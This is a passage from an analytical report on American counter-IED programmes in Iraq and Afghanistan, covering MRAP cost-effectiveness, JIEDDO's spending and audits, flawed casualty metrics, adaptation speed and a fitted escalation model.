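The timing of the purchase probably matters more than any of these objections. Casualties were already falling when MRAPs arrived, and units with MRAPs had casualties on about a quarter as many days as units with moderately armoured vehicles. When Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough adjustment for this, the cost per life saved by MRAPs fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well below their benchmark. This suggests that MRAPs would have been worth buying in 2005 or 2006, when bombs under vehicles were killing many more soldiers.

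Lamb and colleagues estimate that supplying MRAPs on the timetable of the 2005 request would have prevented about 1,600 American deaths by the end of 2008. This is best read as an upper limit because it assumes that insurgents would have kept attacking in the same way, which events in Afghanistan make unlikely.

### Simple bombs in Afghanistan

Most MRAPs were too heavy for Afghanistan's roads and poor at crossing rough ground, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter version, the M-ATV, which weighed 12 tons instead of 14 to 24. By July 2011 it had sent almost 7,000 M-ATVs and nearly 8,000 older MRAPs to Afghanistan, many of which stood unused.

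The M-ATV, which the Pentagon had bought for its lightness, did well at first. Insurgents then made larger bombs, which cancelled much of its protection, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon responded by ordering 5,100 sets of extra armour for $245 million. The armour made the vehicle heavier but was meant to let it withstand explosions twice as large.

The typical Afghan bomb was much simpler than an EFP. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* (2011), a summary of Shachtman's article, describes "no-tech" bombs of wood and fertiliser that exploded when someone stepped on or drove over them. According to declassified military data in the Small Arms Survey (2013), victims set off 48 percent of the IEDs in Afghanistan in 2011, and attackers set off 22 percent by command. The trigger was unknown for 28 percent. Victims set off about two in three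 of the bombs with a known trigger, compared with just over a quarter of all bombs in Iraq in October 2007.

The figures for Afghanistan come from several sources that count different things. The table includes data from JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation, and casualty figures from Inter Press Service. The spring 2010 count, from *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010), is more than 1,000 incidents for March, April and May. This is probably a monthly figure, because Solis reports more than 800 for July 2009 alone.

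| Year | IEDs in Afghanistan | American casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | About 25 wounded by IEDs in July |
| 2009 | Over 800 incidents in July | – |
| 2010 | Over 1,000 incidents a month in spring | 259 killed and 3,339 wounded by IEDs, including 378 wounded in July |
| 2011 | 16,554 found or exploded, about 1,380 a month | 204 killed and 3,530 wounded by IEDs |
| 2012 | Attacks on foot patrols down 25 percent in the year to mid-July | From all causes, deaths down 29 percent and wounded down 10 percent in the first eight months |

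About 15 times as many Americans were wounded in July 2010 as in July 2008. The United States sent many more troops to Afghanistan in those years, so the rise overstates any increase in the bombs' effectiveness. Deaths per attack had been steady since April 2009. Stratfor, using JIEDDO data up to early 2010, noted that ineffective bombs were increasing faster than those that caused harm, and suggested that the M-ATV might be part of the reason.

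In the spring of 2010, nearly half of the recorded incidents were explosions, so troops or local people had found slightly more than half of the bombs first. Bombs with little metal are hard to find with a metal detector. Dogs can smell the explosive whatever the trigger is made of, but they need trained handlers and cannot work all day in the heat. Tips from residents help with any kind of bomb, but they appeared to be declining at the start of 2010.

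Soldiers on foot had no hull to protect them, so if bombers were turning away from MRAPs, as Rohlfs and Sullivan suspected they might, attacks on foot patrols should have increased. The evidence is mixed. Breaking Defense reports that in 2011 troops who found or hit a bomb were more often than not riding in MRAPs. Attacks on foot patrols fell by 25 percent in the period to mid-2012, but this may have had little to do with better defences, because the Americans were moving thousands of troops out of Kandahar and Helmand, where many of the casualties had occurred.

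Because the bombs were hard to detect or jam, the Americans also tried to cut off the supply of explosive. Reason's *Afghanistan* cites JIEDDO's estimate that 80 percent of the fertiliser-based bombs in Afghanistan were made with Pakistani material and that these bombs caused 90 percent of American casualties. The 90 percent is presumably a share of IED casualties, because IEDs of every kind caused only about half of American deaths in 2011.

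The Afghan government banned the fertiliser most used in bombs in 2010, but the ban did not apply in Pakistan, where the fertiliser was produced and farmers used it legally. Senator Robert Casey and other Americans pressed Pakistani officials to stop it from reaching Afghanistan. By 2013, American officials reported that some bomb-makers had switched to a different industrial chemical, which also came from Pakistan. The IRA had also changed explosives under similar pressure. Fertiliser controls may have made bombs harder or more expensive to build, but the high number of bombs in 2011 shows that material was not yet scarce.

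### Is a return to simpler weapons a success for the defence?

American officials had reason to welcome attackers' switch to pressure plates, because an attacker who uses one cannot choose to hit an officer's vehicle or spare a school bus. But a pressure plate has no wire that could lead soldiers to the attacker. He is exposed only while laying the device, and a small group can lay many of them and leave.

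The change may have made each bomb less deadly for soldiers. In 2011 one American died for about every 80 bombs found or exploded in Afghanistan, compared with one for every 40 attacks in Iraq up to September 2007. The real difference could be smaller, because the two counts may differ in how they treat bombs that soldiers found, and they leave out deaths among allied troops. IEDs also wounded more Americans for each one they killed, about 17 in Afghanistan in 2011 compared with roughly nine in Iraq. MRAPs and better medical care probably both contributed to this.

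The number of wounded is less encouraging. In 2011 IEDs wounded 294 Americans a month in Afghanistan, not far below the average of 336 in Iraq between 2004 and 2008, even though the American force in Afghanistan was smaller. Injuries could be severe even when armour worked as intended. On 19 March 2011 a bomb in Logar province threw a 20-ton MRAP at least ten feet forward. All seven people inside survived, including the journalist who wrote the Breaking Defense article, but two were unconscious and badly hurt, and three others had concussions, cuts or broken bones.

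It is also doubtful how far jamming pushed Afghan insurgents towards simple bombs. Jammers made radio triggers less useful, but fertiliser and pressure plates were cheap and available from the start, so the insurgents might have chosen them anyway. Crediting jammers with the change would require knowing what the insurgents would have used without them.

Afghan civilians suffered much of the harm. The United Nations documented 782 IED incidents in 2012, more than two a day, according to the Counter-IED Report's *Afghanistan in Transition*. The Monitor's *Victim-activated IED Casualties* (2011) counts victim-activated bombs as landmines in practice, because they harm whoever disturbs them. The IRA had stopped forcing victims to drive its bombs when its own supporters objected, but Afghan insurgents kept laying pressure plates on roads that villagers used. Bombs triggered by radio or wire would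 not necessarily have spared civilians, however. The Small Arms Survey attributes most civilian IED casualties worldwide to mass-casualty attacks aimed at civilians and to car bombs in places they frequent.

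## What did JIEDDO buy, and what evidence was there that it worked?

Congress gave JIEDDO more than $16 billion through fiscal 2009. Soldiers and commanders valued much of what it bought, but auditors repeatedly found that JIEDDO could not show how much safer the money had made anyone. One of its preferred statistics, the number of bombs attackers needed to cause one casualty, could improve while casualties rose.

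### From 12 people to 3,100

The effort began in 2003 as an Army task force with 12 members. In 2004 senior commanders asked for something like the Manhattan Project. In June 2005 the Pentagon replaced several temporary groups with one joint task force. It turned that task force into JIEDDO in early 2006 and placed it directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official.

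By September 2008 about 3,100 people worked for JIEDDO, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008). Only 468 were permanent staff, and 192 of those were contractors. Funding grew from $100 million in fiscal 2004 to more than $4 billion a year in 2007 and 2008. Nearly all the money came through emergency war spending, which got less scrutiny from Congress than the regular defence budget. The $16 billion does not include MRAPs or at least $1.5 billion that other parts of the Pentagon spent on defences against IEDs.

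As the wars wound down, the Pentagon looked for a lasting role for JIEDDO. In 2015 it made the organisation a combat support agency with a broader mission and a new name, the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency. *Department realigns counter-IED capabilities* (Lewis, 2016) reported that Congress would not let it remain a separate agency, and in October 2016 it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Two years later, *Improvised Threats* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reported that officials across the Pentagon were unsure which threats it was supposed to counter. One draft definition was broad enough to cover threats in space and cyberspace.

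### Three lines of work

JIEDDO divided its work into "defeat the device", "attack the network" and "train the force". In fiscal 2007 and 2008, it spent 56 percent of its money on defeating the device, 30 percent on attacking the network, 12 percent on training, and the rest on staff and offices.

"Defeat the device" covered everything that dealt with a bomb already in place. The largest items included jammers, and JIEDDO had fielded more than 37,000 of them by late 2008. It also spent $67 million on rakes that vehicles used to pull up command wires and $33 million on a detector for buried bombs. These products could save lives quickly, but they did nothing to stop bombers from trying again.

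"Attack the network" was meant to find the people who paid for, built and laid the bombs. JIEDDO set up an intelligence centre that combined information from many agencies and answered about 170 requests a month from units in the field. JIEDDO also paid for surveillance sensors on drones and hired experienced police and federal investigators to teach soldiers how to question suspects and collect evidence. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, who ran JIEDDO in 2008, said that in 18 months the centre had supported 213 missions in which troops killed or captured 691 important targets.

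The House Armed Services Committee replied that such numbers mattered only if JIEDDO could link them to a fall in effective attacks. The centre also cited the number of visits to its website as a sign of demand, but its own staff told congressional investigators that most of the visits came from JIEDDO personnel.

"Train the force" prepared units before they deployed. In fiscal 2008 JIEDDO spent nearly $194 million on 29 training lanes, stretches of road with mock bombs hidden along them. It also paid for instructors with recent combat experience and for role-players who acted as villagers and insurgents. The armed services praised this training, which is good evidence that it was useful. But they regarded it as free because JIEDDO paid for it, so their praise is poor evidence that it was worth the price.

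### Buying quickly

The Pentagon's ordinary budget works on a two-year cycle, which is too slow to counter an enemy who can change a trigger in days. JIEDDO had three years to spend each appropriation, and the Pentagon could move its money between research, purchasing and operations without first asking Congress. Its director could approve projects of up to $25 million, and larger ones went to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

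In November 2007 JIEDDO adopted a formal purchasing process. Units in the field or outside experts identified a need, and JIEDDO told industry what it wanted. It funded the most promising proposals, tested the products, sent those that passed to the war zone and assessed how they performed there. It aimed to find and develop a countermeasure in 4 to 12 months and to deploy and assess it within 12 to 24 months. JIEDDO officials said the process had cut the time from recognising a threat to fielding a response from years to months.

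JIEDDO accepted that some projects would fail. Meigs, its first director, argued that nobody could field new equipment quickly without taking that risk. The House investigators agreed, but added that tolerance for failure should depend on how many soldiers were dying. This rule is sensible, but accepting failures is only useful if someone notices them, so an agency that buys quickly also needs to assess each product carefully once it reaches the field.

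JIEDDO was supposed to hand successful products to the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marines within two years, and the service that took over a product then had to pay to keep it running. The services' budgets ran on a different schedule from JIEDDO's, so money for a working product could run out during the handover.

### Who was keeping track?

JIEDDO was supposed to coordinate everything the Pentagon did about IEDs, but it had no complete list of those efforts. Solis told Congress in October 2009 that JIEDDO and the services kept separate databases, and that JIEDDO was building a new one that would cover only projects it funded. A 2008 military study had counted 185 separate efforts to attack enemy networks, with nobody coordinating them, and called the arrangement an "ad-hocracy".

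The auditors showed that duplication was likely, but they did not estimate its cost. Some overlap was also worth paying for, as the near-cancellation of the Duke jammer had shown, but nobody could tell deliberate overlap from accidental overlap without a list of projects. The Pentagon generally agreed with the recommendations in GAO's full report, published the same day.

For a July 2010 report, Solis and his team at GAO then examined 56 of the 497 projects in JIEDDO's records. They took the 20 most expensive in each line of work and left out four that the Pentagon's inspector general was already auditing. These projects were not typical, but they accounted for $4.67 billion.

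JIEDDO had exempted 26 of the 56, worth $1.5 billion, from its approval process by calling them overhead. The difference between a project and overhead could be very small. For example, JIEDDO reviewed a contract for role-players with speaking parts but treated a similar contract for silent extras as overhead.

Of the 30 projects that did go through the process, 22 had skipped steps or lacked paperwork. For 13 of them, JIEDDO released money before getting the outside review or approval its rules required. In one case it committed $28.7 million to a $348 million project almost a month before the Deputy Secretary approved it. People can die in a war because of a month's delay, so committing the money early may have been right. But JIEDDO often had no record of why it had made such decisions, and in five cases it could not find the file.

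JIEDDO also had too few people who could have caught these problems. Its internal review office had one employee, who left in February 2009 without setting up a system of controls. When another office questioned how JIEDDO tested its products, managers removed testing from that office's responsibilities, and an internal audit later showed that the questions were justified. In February 2010 four outside experts found that JIEDDO, whose largest job was buying equipment, had no positions for people experienced in managing purchases.

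### Could anyone tell what worked?

The House investigators concluded in November 2008 that it was impossible to demonstrate which of JIEDDO's projects worked, or how well. They had held a hearing, interviewed officials and visited military commands in the United States, but they had not been to Iraq or Afghanistan. Their finding was about JIEDDO's evidence, which they could judge from Washington, and does not mean that the projects had failed.

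JIEDDO had recently chosen some new measures, including the number of vehicles destroyed, the share of bombs that troops found first and the local population's support for bombers, but it had not yet produced a full set of data for them. Two years later, GAO found that JIEDDO was still mostly measuring its own activity, such as how quickly it answered urgent requests. Response times don't show whether the equipment supplied, such as a jammer, worked.

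JIEDDO officials replied that they could not establish a statistical link between their projects and the trend in attacks, and that soldiers in combat had more urgent things to do than collect data. Both points are fair. New armour, new jammers, extra troops and changes in local politics often came within months of one another, which made their effects hard to separate.

Still, JIEDDO could have learned more than it did. Equipment reached units at different times, so analysts could have compared units that had it with units still waiting. Rohlfs and Sullivan later made a similar comparison for armoured vehicles. Such comparisons can mislead because commanders tend to send new equipment to the most dangerous places first. Analysts can partly adjust for this if someone has recorded where the equipment went and when.

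The most worrying case in the 2010 report concerns data that JIEDDO already had. A general in Iraq had asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, to compare the number of IED incidents before and after one project meant to reduce attacks arrived. Incidents had gone up. This does not prove that the project failed, since attacks may have been rising in those areas anyway. But JIEDDO officials told GAO that they had not analysed the data because it would not demonstrate effectiveness.

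The Pentagon accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations and promised to plan how to assess each project while developing it. There are signs that this helped. GAO later noted that JIEDDO had fixed the weakness in its controls by August 2014. JIEDDO's own data also showed a better balance of proven to unproven projects, and faster deployment in 2010 to 2012 than in 2007 to 2009.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016) examined 95 projects that the agency had handed over or ended between October 2012 and July 2015. The agency had handed over eight of them, costing $112.5 million, to the services or combatant commands without enough data to say whether they worked. That is 7 or 8 percent of the 95 projects' total value, which the audit gives as $1.6 billion in one place and $1.4 billion in another.

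This was partly because troops were leaving. The Army had kept a team in the war zones to collect data on new equipment, but it stopped this work in December 2013 without telling the agency. After that, the agency gathered most of its data from units that had returned home. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, had also failed to ensure that the services reported on equipment they had received.

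The agency's director objected to parts of the audit. He said the agency had assessed all eight projects and had separately tested their basic performance, but lacked data from the field. The auditors added this to their report and replied that the tests had still not allowed him to reach a conclusion. He also conceded that the agency had given the Army unproven software for reporting on weapons because the Army wanted it quickly. The agency had spent $6.1 million on the software, and the Army spent another $10.9 million over two years before deciding it was not worth the cost.

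Eight projects out of 95 is a much better result than the earlier audits would suggest, but the other 87 didn't necessarily work, because the agency could also rate a project as ineffective or as proven with limitations. The published audit withholds the ratings of individual projects. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the organisation an award in 2015 for its work from 2006 to 2012, citing its direct assistance to American and allied forces (*Carter Awards DoD's IED Agency Unit Award*, 2015). The organisation surely did help, since thousands of its jammers were in use, but the award doesn't show how much it helped or at what cost, which is what the auditors had asked.

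### Bombs per casualty

JIEDDO and senior Pentagon officials often pointed out that attackers in Iraq needed more and more bombs to cause each American casualty. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, reports that the number rose from five to 20 and credits armour and jammers for the increase. But attackers can cancel such a gain by laying more bombs, as they had already done in Iraq.

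Suppose attackers lay 1,000 bombs in one year and cause 200 casualties, or one for every five bombs. The next year they lay 6,000 bombs and cause 300 casualties, or one for every 20. The number of bombs per casualty has quadrupled, which counts as an improvement, but casualties have risen by half. Casualties fall only if the number of bombs per casualty grows faster than the number of bombs.

The ratio doesn't show how many casualties the defences prevented, because that depends on how many bombs the attackers would have laid without them. If the attackers would have laid 6,000 anyway, those bombs would have caused 1,200 casualties at the old rate, so the defences prevented 900. If they laid the extra 5,000 because their bombs had stopped working, the defences prevented far fewer, and perhaps none.

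The measure still gives some indication of the effort and risk bombing required of the attackers. Metz wanted to make bombing so risky and expensive that insurgents would turn to something else, and having to lay six times as many bombs does expose more people to capture. But the House investigators noted that bombs remain an effective weapon for a group that can lay enough extra ones to cause the same number of casualties or more.

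The ratio can also change for reasons that have little to do with JIEDDO:

- Residents may report more bombs. Troops then clear them, and each one counts as a bomb that hurt nobody.
- The services may improve their armour or surveillance, most of which JIEDDO did not pay for.
- Soldiers may patrol less or travel by helicopter, so that fewer of them pass each bomb.
- Bombers may turn to local police or civilians. If the count includes those bombs but only American casualties, the ratio improves while other people die.
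- Attackers may switch to small, cheap bombs, or lose their best bomb-makers.
- Search teams may find more old or faulty bombs that would never have gone off.

The number of bombs per casualty also depends on whether "casualty" includes the wounded or only the dead. CSIS warned in 2010 that the same raw data on IEDs could be presented in many ways, and that a measure published without its data was a "black box". The warning applies to this ratio, because officials usually gave it without saying which bombs and casualties it included.

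The share of bombs that troops found before they exploded is a better measure of searching, but it can't explain the fall in explosions in Iraq during 2007. Miles, writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported 3,239 incidents in March, including 1,641 explosions and 1,489 bombs that troops found and cleared. In October there were 1,560 incidents, including 763 explosions and 767 bombs cleared. The share cleared rose only from 46 to 49 percent. If the same share had exploded in October as in March, there would have been 790 explosions, only 27 more than there were. Almost all of the drop of 878 explosions happened because there were fewer bombs.

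JIEDDO's work against bomb-making networks may have contributed to that, but many other factors did too. Metz gave local people much of the credit. In *Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says*, a report from the American military's media service, DVIDS, he called human intelligence "the coin of the realm" and singled out the Sons of Iraq, local groups who told troops where bombs were buried.

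In Afghanistan, the share of bombs that troops found rose while the share that residents reported fell. According to War on the Rocks, troops found and cleared 40 percent of bombs early in both wars and 60 percent by the end of 2011. But residents reported just over 9 percent of the bombs in Afghanistan in 2006 and only 1 percent in June 2010, according to Inter Press Service. The rising share found was a good sign about searching, but it obscured a worrying sign about how far Afghans trusted the troops. JIEDDO's next director, Lieutenant General Michael Oates, also considered that trust important.

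### Why the official counts differ

Official totals for IEDs seem to contradict each other. Atkinson reported more than 81,000 attacks in Iraq alone by September 2007, while GAO reported about 9,000 incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan together between January 2007 and February 2018, with about 23,000 casualties. The periods barely overlap, but that can't explain the gap, because Oates's figures in DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010) include nearly 24,000 incidents in Iraq in 2007, more than twice GAO's total for 11 years of both wars.

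| Count | Period | Total | What it most likely includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, Iraq | March 2003 to September 2007 | Over 81,000 | Bombs that exploded and bombs that troops found |
| Miles, Iraq | March 2007 | 3,239 | Both, with separate figures for each |
| DVIDS, Iraq | 2007 | Nearly 24,000 | Both |
| DVIDS, Afghanistan | 2009 | 8,994 | Both |
| GAO, both wars | January 2007 to February 2018 | About 9,000 | Only attacks that killed or wounded American or allied troops |

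Atkinson's figure of 81,000 "attacks" almost certainly includes bombs that troops found before they exploded, although the Pentagon sometimes used the word only for bombs that exploded. The total averages 1,500 a month over 54 months, but there were only 1,641 explosions in March 2007, one of the worst months of the war, and there must have been far fewer per month in the quieter early years. This makes it fairer to compare Iraq's one American death for every 40 attacks with Afghanistan's one for every 80 bombs in 2011, because both counts seem to include bombs that never went off.

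GAO took its figure of 9,000 incidents from the Pentagon and did not define "incident", except to say that the incidents targeted American and allied forces. The figure probably counts only attacks that hurt at least one soldier, because GAO's numbers work out to about 2.6 casualties per incident, whereas in Iraq it had come to take around 20 bombs to cause one casualty. The casualty total is plausible on this reading, since IEDs killed or wounded more than 7,000 Americans in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 alone.

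Published figures for only some of those years add up to about 64,000 bombs found or exploded in the two countries. If the 9,000 are the bombs that hurt American or allied troops, they make up at most 14 percent of the total, since including the missing years would lower the share. That fits the figure of under 10 percent that Lamb and colleagues gave for Iraq in autumn 2007.

Even the larger counts leave out some bombs. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* defines an incident as a bomb that insurgents placed and that either exploded or was found. A bomb that a jammer blocked and nobody noticed would not appear in the count, so the statistics JIEDDO used to defend itself may omit some of its clearest successes.

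## How fast did each side adapt?

In the few cases from Iraq with usable dates, attackers found a way round a new defence in roughly three to nine months. American forces took one and a half to four years to protect most of their vehicles against a new kind of attack. Both sides moved much faster when they could use something that already existed.

The table shows how long defenders took to field countermeasures and how long attackers took to respond. A time is "documented" if a source gives the interval or firm start and end dates, "estimated" if it comes from approximate dates, and "asserted" if someone stated it without supporting dates.

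| Conflict | Step | Measure | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1980s | Army modifies its equipment against a captured IRA device | Fielding | Within 1 month of the find | Documented, by the Army's side only |
| Northern Ireland, 1983 | IRA recovers if the British crack a new code | Response | At least 12 months | Asserted, as a forecast |
| Northern Ireland, undated | British defeat systems that Maguire tested | Fielding | 8 years | Asserted, by Maguire |
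| Afghanistan, 2002 | First Acorn jammers arrive | Fielding, first units only | 45 days after the request | Documented |
| Afghanistan, from 2002 | Bomb-makers get round Acorn | Response | "Soon", or not within 5 years | Asserted; sources conflict |
| Iraq, 2003 to 2005 | Jammers spread against short-range radio triggers | Fielding | About 24 months | Estimated |
| Iraq, 2004 to 2005 | Attackers move to more powerful radios | Response | About 6 months | Estimated |
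| Iraq, 2004 to 2005 | Attackers get round one maker's Warlock jammer | Response | 3 to 9 months | Estimated, from weak sources |
| Iraq, 2005 to 2007 | Jammers spread against powerful radios | Fielding | 18 to 30 months | Estimated |
| Iraq, 2005 | Attackers bury larger bombs as Humvees get armour | Response | Under way before the Army met its armour target | Documented |
| Iraq, 2005 to 2008 | MRAPs spread against buried bombs | Fielding | 3 to 4 years | Estimated |
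| Iraq, 2006 | New settings reach existing jammers | Fielding | Weeks | Asserted |

Only three of the 12 times are documented, and two of those are quick defensive successes, which an army has good reason to record. Neither is a full fielding time. The British Army's month began when soldiers found the IRA device, and the 45 days for Acorn covered only the delivery of a few dozen jammers to one air base.

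The sources disagree about what happened to Acorn next. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising Shachtman's article, says that bombers soon learned to switch frequencies. Atkinson's more detailed account is that the jammer and the trigger both lasted five years. Both accounts could be partly right if some bomb-makers switched and others did not.

The evidence on the Warlock jammer made by TMC Design, a small company in New Mexico, is also thin. *Buying regs gumming up IED fight* (2005), an article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that TMC signed a contract for 845 of these jammers in the summer of 2004. After insurgents found a way round them, the company proposed an upgrade to the Army in March 2005. StrategyPage says TMC heard of the problem in autumn 2004 and fixed it quickly. The two accounts may describe separate gaps, or the same gap with one date wrong. Both articles blame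 military bureaucracy for slow upgrades, but they appeared four days apart in May 2005 and may share a source.

The attackers seemed to adapt quickly partly because the defenders were slow to deploy new equipment. Two of the Iraqi responses, the larger buried bombs and the more powerful radios, came before the defence was fully deployed. A bomb-maker who encounters a new defence on a few vehicles may have a year or more to find a way round it before most vehicles have it.

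### Who said that insurgents adapted in days?

People often claim that insurgents adapted in days or weeks while armies took months or years. In *There was a two-year learning curve*, a retired lieutenant colonel tells Atkinson (2007) that the enemy could change "in hours, or days", but gives no example.

Other officials and executives made similar statements. Colonel Robert Shaw, who commanded an Army unit that advised troops on new tactics, said in *If you don't go after the network* (Atkinson, 2007), "The institution is not designed to react as fast as our enemy reacts." The Wilson Quarterly quotes a passage in which a defence executive told Shachtman that insurgents "were able to outstrip" every countermeasure, especially the Warlock. Freethought Manifesto (2007), a blog, reproduces a news story in which Anthony Zinni, a retired Marine general, says that the enemy had "adapted better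 than we have".

These people knew the subject, but none of them gave dates. Zinni was talking about who adapted better, not who adapted faster. He also said that the Americans had done "nothing" to adapt, although they had tens of thousands of jammers in Iraq at the time. The executive's "every" is too strong as well, since jammers nearly eliminated short-range triggers. The more cautious claims from Wilson, who wrote of months, and the National Research Council, which gave no figure, fit the table better.

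A Washington Post article quoted in Schneier's *IEDs in Iraq* suggests a slower pace. It lists six principal triggers developed in five years, or one every ten months: pressure plates, mobile phones, command wires, two classes of radio control and infrared sensors. It also reports dozens of American technical responses, so the Americans changed their equipment more often than the bombers changed their type of trigger. But many of the American responses did not work, and the trigger count leaves out smaller changes such as a new radio signal.

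Insurgents could change their tactics much faster than they could redesign their bombs. From 24 August to 15 November 2004, the Americans watched 20 kilometres of road north of Baghdad with satellites, spy planes and drones. Analysts had assumed that preparing an ambush took hours or even days, but they soon concluded that the local cells had switched to placing bombs in two hours or less. When bad weather grounded the aircraft for two days, insurgents attacked that stretch six times.

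Over the whole operation, 44 bombs exploded or were found by troops on the ground. An Air Force officer involved could not say that aerial surveillance had detected any of them. This is the best evidence for adaptation within days or weeks, although the cells, which used no new device, may have started working faster before the operation began.

### Reusing old methods and inventing new ones

Adaptation was rapid mainly when a side returned to a method it already knew. The IRA had known how to use command wires for about 20 years when it went back to them. On 13 June 1972, soldiers near Crossmaglen found a group of linked bombs with wires running across the border, according to Hansard (1972).

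Some of the "new" bombs in Iraq also drew on earlier work. The Iraq Inquiry quotes a British intelligence review, written in September and probably in 2003, on the old regime's "long history of state sponsored manufacture of complex IEDs". British forces had found a lot of radio-control hardware during the invasion. Counting from the first radio-controlled attack in 2003 is therefore a poor way to judge how quickly anyone in Iraq could invent a trigger.

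The return to command wires in Iraq was also predictable. In the October report that described wires as uncommon but increasing, British intelligence analysts put radio-controlled bombs at around 75 percent of all IEDs. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they expected better jamming to lead to more bombs triggered by wire and other non-radio methods. The report probably dates from 2004. If so, defenders had about three years to prepare before wires reached 40 percent, although they had no good way to detect a thin wire.

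Attackers' inventions took longer, and some failed. The IRA could fire the Mark 10 mortar almost six years before the weapon caused a major loss. Insurgents in Iraq first used chlorine in a bomb in October 2006 and tried it in 16 more attacks, but an American colonel reported that they found it very difficult to reach a lethal concentration. Well-dated cases of attackers inventing and fielding an entirely new type of trigger within weeks are hard to find in any of the three conflicts.

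Hezbollah had used EFPs with infrared triggers in Lebanon before they reached Iraq in 2004. A task force officer recalled that an Israeli colonel had repeatedly warned the Americans that these weapons would come next. A senior officer at Central Command admitted, "We underestimated them." The Americans could have started work on a defence years before the first attack on their troops, which would have let them field it sooner at little risk.

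Defenders were also fast when they could adapt something old, as with the Acorn and Warlock Green jammers. The Pentagon planned to spend $113 million in fiscal 2007 on mine rollers to counter pressure plates. These heavy cylinders, a technology from the Second World War, set off a bomb ahead of the convoy.

New equipment took much longer to arrive, as the wait for the Duke jammer showed, and many American inventions never became useful defences. The Pentagon spent more than $2 million training honeybees to stick out their tongues when they smelled explosives, then dropped the idea because it was unreliable. In early 2007 it sent 101 microwave devices called Blow Torch, at $175,000 each, for trials against EFPs, but halted their deployment because of persistent faults. Fielding times include only the projects that succeeded, and response times leave out attackers' failed experiments, so both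 understate the average effort behind each success.

Both sides could reuse a known device within weeks or months, and both usually needed a year or more for something new, so they look less unequal when we compare like with like. The biggest remaining difference was scale. A cell could get a new trigger by buying one cordless phone, while the Americans needed jammers for thousands of vehicles. As Rear Admiral Arch Macy told Atkinson, "You can't walk into Circuit City" (an American electronics chain) and ask for 25,000 jammers.

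### What share of the time does a defence hold?

A calculation made for this report, not taken from a published model or measurement, illustrates what such a difference in speed could mean. If attackers need A = 30 days to get round a defence and defenders then need D = 180 days to field the next one, the protected share of the time is A / (A + D), which is 30 / 210, or 14 percent.

The estimates from Iraq give similar results. With a response time of six months and a fielding time of 18 to 30 months, the protected share is between 17 and 25 percent. But if Acorn remained effective for five years after a wait of 45 days, the first vehicles to get it were protected from that trigger about 98 percent of the time. The formula can therefore be used to argue that defence is hopeless or that it is easy, depending on the example chosen.

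Old jammers kept blocking the old triggers even after some attackers found a way round them, so they still protected against attackers who lacked the new method. The most important assumption in the calculation is that this protection ends as soon as a way round is found. If the old defence instead stops half of all attacks during the D days, average protection rises from 14 to 57 percent, because the defence stops everything for 30 days and half of everything for 180. The formula is then (A + sD) / (A + D), where s is the share of attacks that the old defence still stops.

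The calculation also assumes that a working defence stops every attack, that it reaches everyone on the same day, and that the two sides take turns. In Iraq, both sides worked at the same time. Some vehicles got their first jammer after attackers had found a way round it, so those vehicles were never fully protected. Defenders could also gain time by starting on the next jammer before the current one failed. If they started 90 days early in the first example, the wait would fall to 90 days and the protected share would rise from 14 to 25 percent.

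### A curve fitted to fatal days

In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (*Science*, July 2011), Johnson, Carran and colleagues tried to describe the contest by looking at how quickly deaths followed one another, without dating any devices. JIEDDO helped pay for the research.

They took coalition deaths from the public website iCasualties, from 2001 for Afghanistan and 2003 for Iraq, in both cases up to summer 2010. A "fatal day" was a day on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. They then measured the gaps between fatal days and fitted this formula to each province:

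τ_n = τ_1 n^(-b)

Here τ_n is the nth interval between fatal days, τ_1 is the first, and b describes how fast the intervals shrink. If τ_1 is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 4th interval is 100 divided by the square root of 4, or 50 days, and the 16th is 25 days. With a larger b, fatal days become frequent sooner, as this table shows for the same first interval.

| Interval | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
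|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 4th | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 16th | 100 days | 25 days | About 6 days |

Researchers use the same type of curve to describe factories and surgical teams that get faster with practice. In the Afghan provinces, the escalation rate b rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of τ_1, the time between the first two fatal days, so provinces with a longer wait for the second fatal day later escalated faster. The line fitted well (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). For a first interval of 100 days, it gives a b of 0.57 and a 16th interval of about 21 days.

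Johnson and colleagues used the line to predict later fatal days from the first interval alone. They show good matches for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah over periods of up to several years. They write that their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude, so it could still have been several times too high or too low. As the war went on, fatal days tended to arrive later than predicted, which they took as a sign that the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

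Their explanation takes its name from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The insurgents are the Red Queen and the military is the Blue King. If a coin toss after each fatal day adds one step to the Red Queen's lead on heads and removes one on tails, the lead's typical distance from its starting point after n tosses grows with the square root of n. If a larger lead means more frequent deaths, the intervals between fatal days shrink at the rate given by b = 0.5.

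If the military never adapted, the insurgents' lead would grow steadily and b would be 1, while if it kept pace, b would stay near 0. The values for the provinces were scattered around 0.5, as the coin-toss version suggests. But this scatter is weak evidence for the theory, which also allows higher or lower values depending on how well each side adapts.

The study measures the pace of deaths, not of technical change. A fatal day counts the same whether the bomb used an old wire or a new sensor, and a day when jammers stopped ten bombs does not count. In Iraq, IED attacks went from one every 48 minutes in 2005, by Atkinson's count, to one every 15 minutes in early 2007. For part of that time, jammers were defeating the attackers' main trigger. A curve based on deaths could therefore show the insurgents pulling ahead while they were losing the technical contest over radio.

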